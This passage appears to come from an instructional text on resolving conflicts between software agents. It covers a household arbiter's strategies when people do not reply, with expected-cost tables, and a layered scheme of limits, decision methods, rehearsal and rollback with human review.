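Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the change, the agents never repeated the earlier failures, but they made smaller mistakes, such as asking a few minutes too soon. Some people adapted to their agents by coming to meetings early, so that the agents would not decide they were late and delay the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page.

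The users were researchers testing their own system, and they all wanted meetings to start on time. For Ana and Ben, the method would also require Ben's agent to count costs that fall on Ana's budget.

### If nobody answers

An arbiter can also use transfer-of-control strategies to decide what to do when neither Ana nor Ben replies. Suppose it has to renew the car insurance and is unsure which of two policies they want. It has a 20% chance of picking the wrong one. Changing the policy afterwards would cost $150, as would missing the deadline. Asking costs $5, and there is a 60% chance of a reply in time. The insurer would extend the deadline by a day for $10, which would raise the chance of a reply to 95%.

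| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Decide without asking | $30 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | $65 |
| Ask, then decide at the deadline | $17 |
| Ask, extend the deadline if necessary, then decide | $10.50 |

The last figure is the sum of the $5 for asking, a 40% chance of paying $10 for the extension, and a 5% chance of still having no reply and facing the $30 expected loss. Asking without a plan for getting no reply is the worst of the four strategies, even though asking is worthwhile.

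In the original dispute, the arbiter could pay the first $320 instalment if nobody has answered by the bank's cut-off time. Other disputes have no such compromise, so the couple should choose a default in advance, preferably one that is easy to reverse.

When only one person answers, the arbiter should treat that answer as one side of the case rather than as the decision. If Ben replies while Ana is on a plane, the arbiter should apply the default unless the couple have agreed that either of them can decide alone.

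### Combining the mechanisms

An arbiter that had to settle every clash would soon have too much to do. Janz and colleagues consider binding decisions by a coordinator dependable and transparent, but say that they do not scale to many agents with conflicting preferences. They recommend combining several mechanisms in a fixed sequence:

1. Limits rule out actions that are unsafe, forbidden or outside an agent's mandate.
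2. A decision method suited to the type of conflict chooses among the remaining actions.
3. A simulated rehearsal tests the chosen action before anyone carries it out.
4. If something still goes wrong, the system returns to its last working state and alerts a person.

For the two departments with $4,000 left, the purchasing system first refuses any order that exceeds the remaining budget or is placed with an unapproved supplier. If two acceptable orders compete, it uses a queue or asks the departments to bid. It then simulates the rest of the month, which may show that a software licence renews next week and that the winning order would leave too little to pay for it. If the simulation misses the renewal, the system can cancel the order, where the supplier allows this, and notify the finance director.

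Each stage makes up for a weakness in another. Without limits, the agents could propose anything, leaving too many possibilities to test in the rehearsal. Without a rehearsal, emergent conflicts would affect the real budget. Relying on the last stage alone would allow more damage, because it acts only after the damage has begun.

For the second stage, and for conflicts that need a rehearsal or a limit instead, Janz and colleagues match remedies to the types of conflict:

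| Type of conflict | Suitable remedies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flat contradiction | Binding decision, priority rule, or refusal and a revised request | One bedroom at 21 and 17 degrees |
| Competing goals | Weighted totals, negotiation or argumentation | Insurance payment and minimum balance |
| Scarce resource | Prices, fixed shares, priority queues or joint optimisation | The last $4,000 of a budget |
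| Clash of order | Advance checks, turn-taking, priority rule or joint optimisation | Phone bill and transfer to savings |
| Side effect | Rehearsal, joint planning or checks afterwards | Open skylight and heating |
| Standing rule | Limits on agents, argumentation, priority rule, or turning the rule into an instruction open to negotiation | Ben's old monthly transfer |

In *argumentation*, agents give reasons for and against each option, and software works out which reasons defeat which. Janz and colleagues recommend argumentation when someone will have to explain and defend the decision. *Joint optimisation* searches for the combination of actions with the lowest total cost.

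They advise designers of network agents to start with binding decisions, weighted totals, negotiation and limits, and to add the other methods later. Dealing with a conflict early also takes less effort. If Ana's agent has access to Ben's minimum before it makes a plan, it can propose instalments and avoid the need for arbitration.

Janz and colleagues say that any ruling that changes the network should need proper authority and leave a record others can check, and that a person should review the ones with significant consequences. Ana and Ben would have to decide what counts as significant. They might let the arbiter settle anything that costs either of them less than $50, and ask to see everything else before any money is paid.
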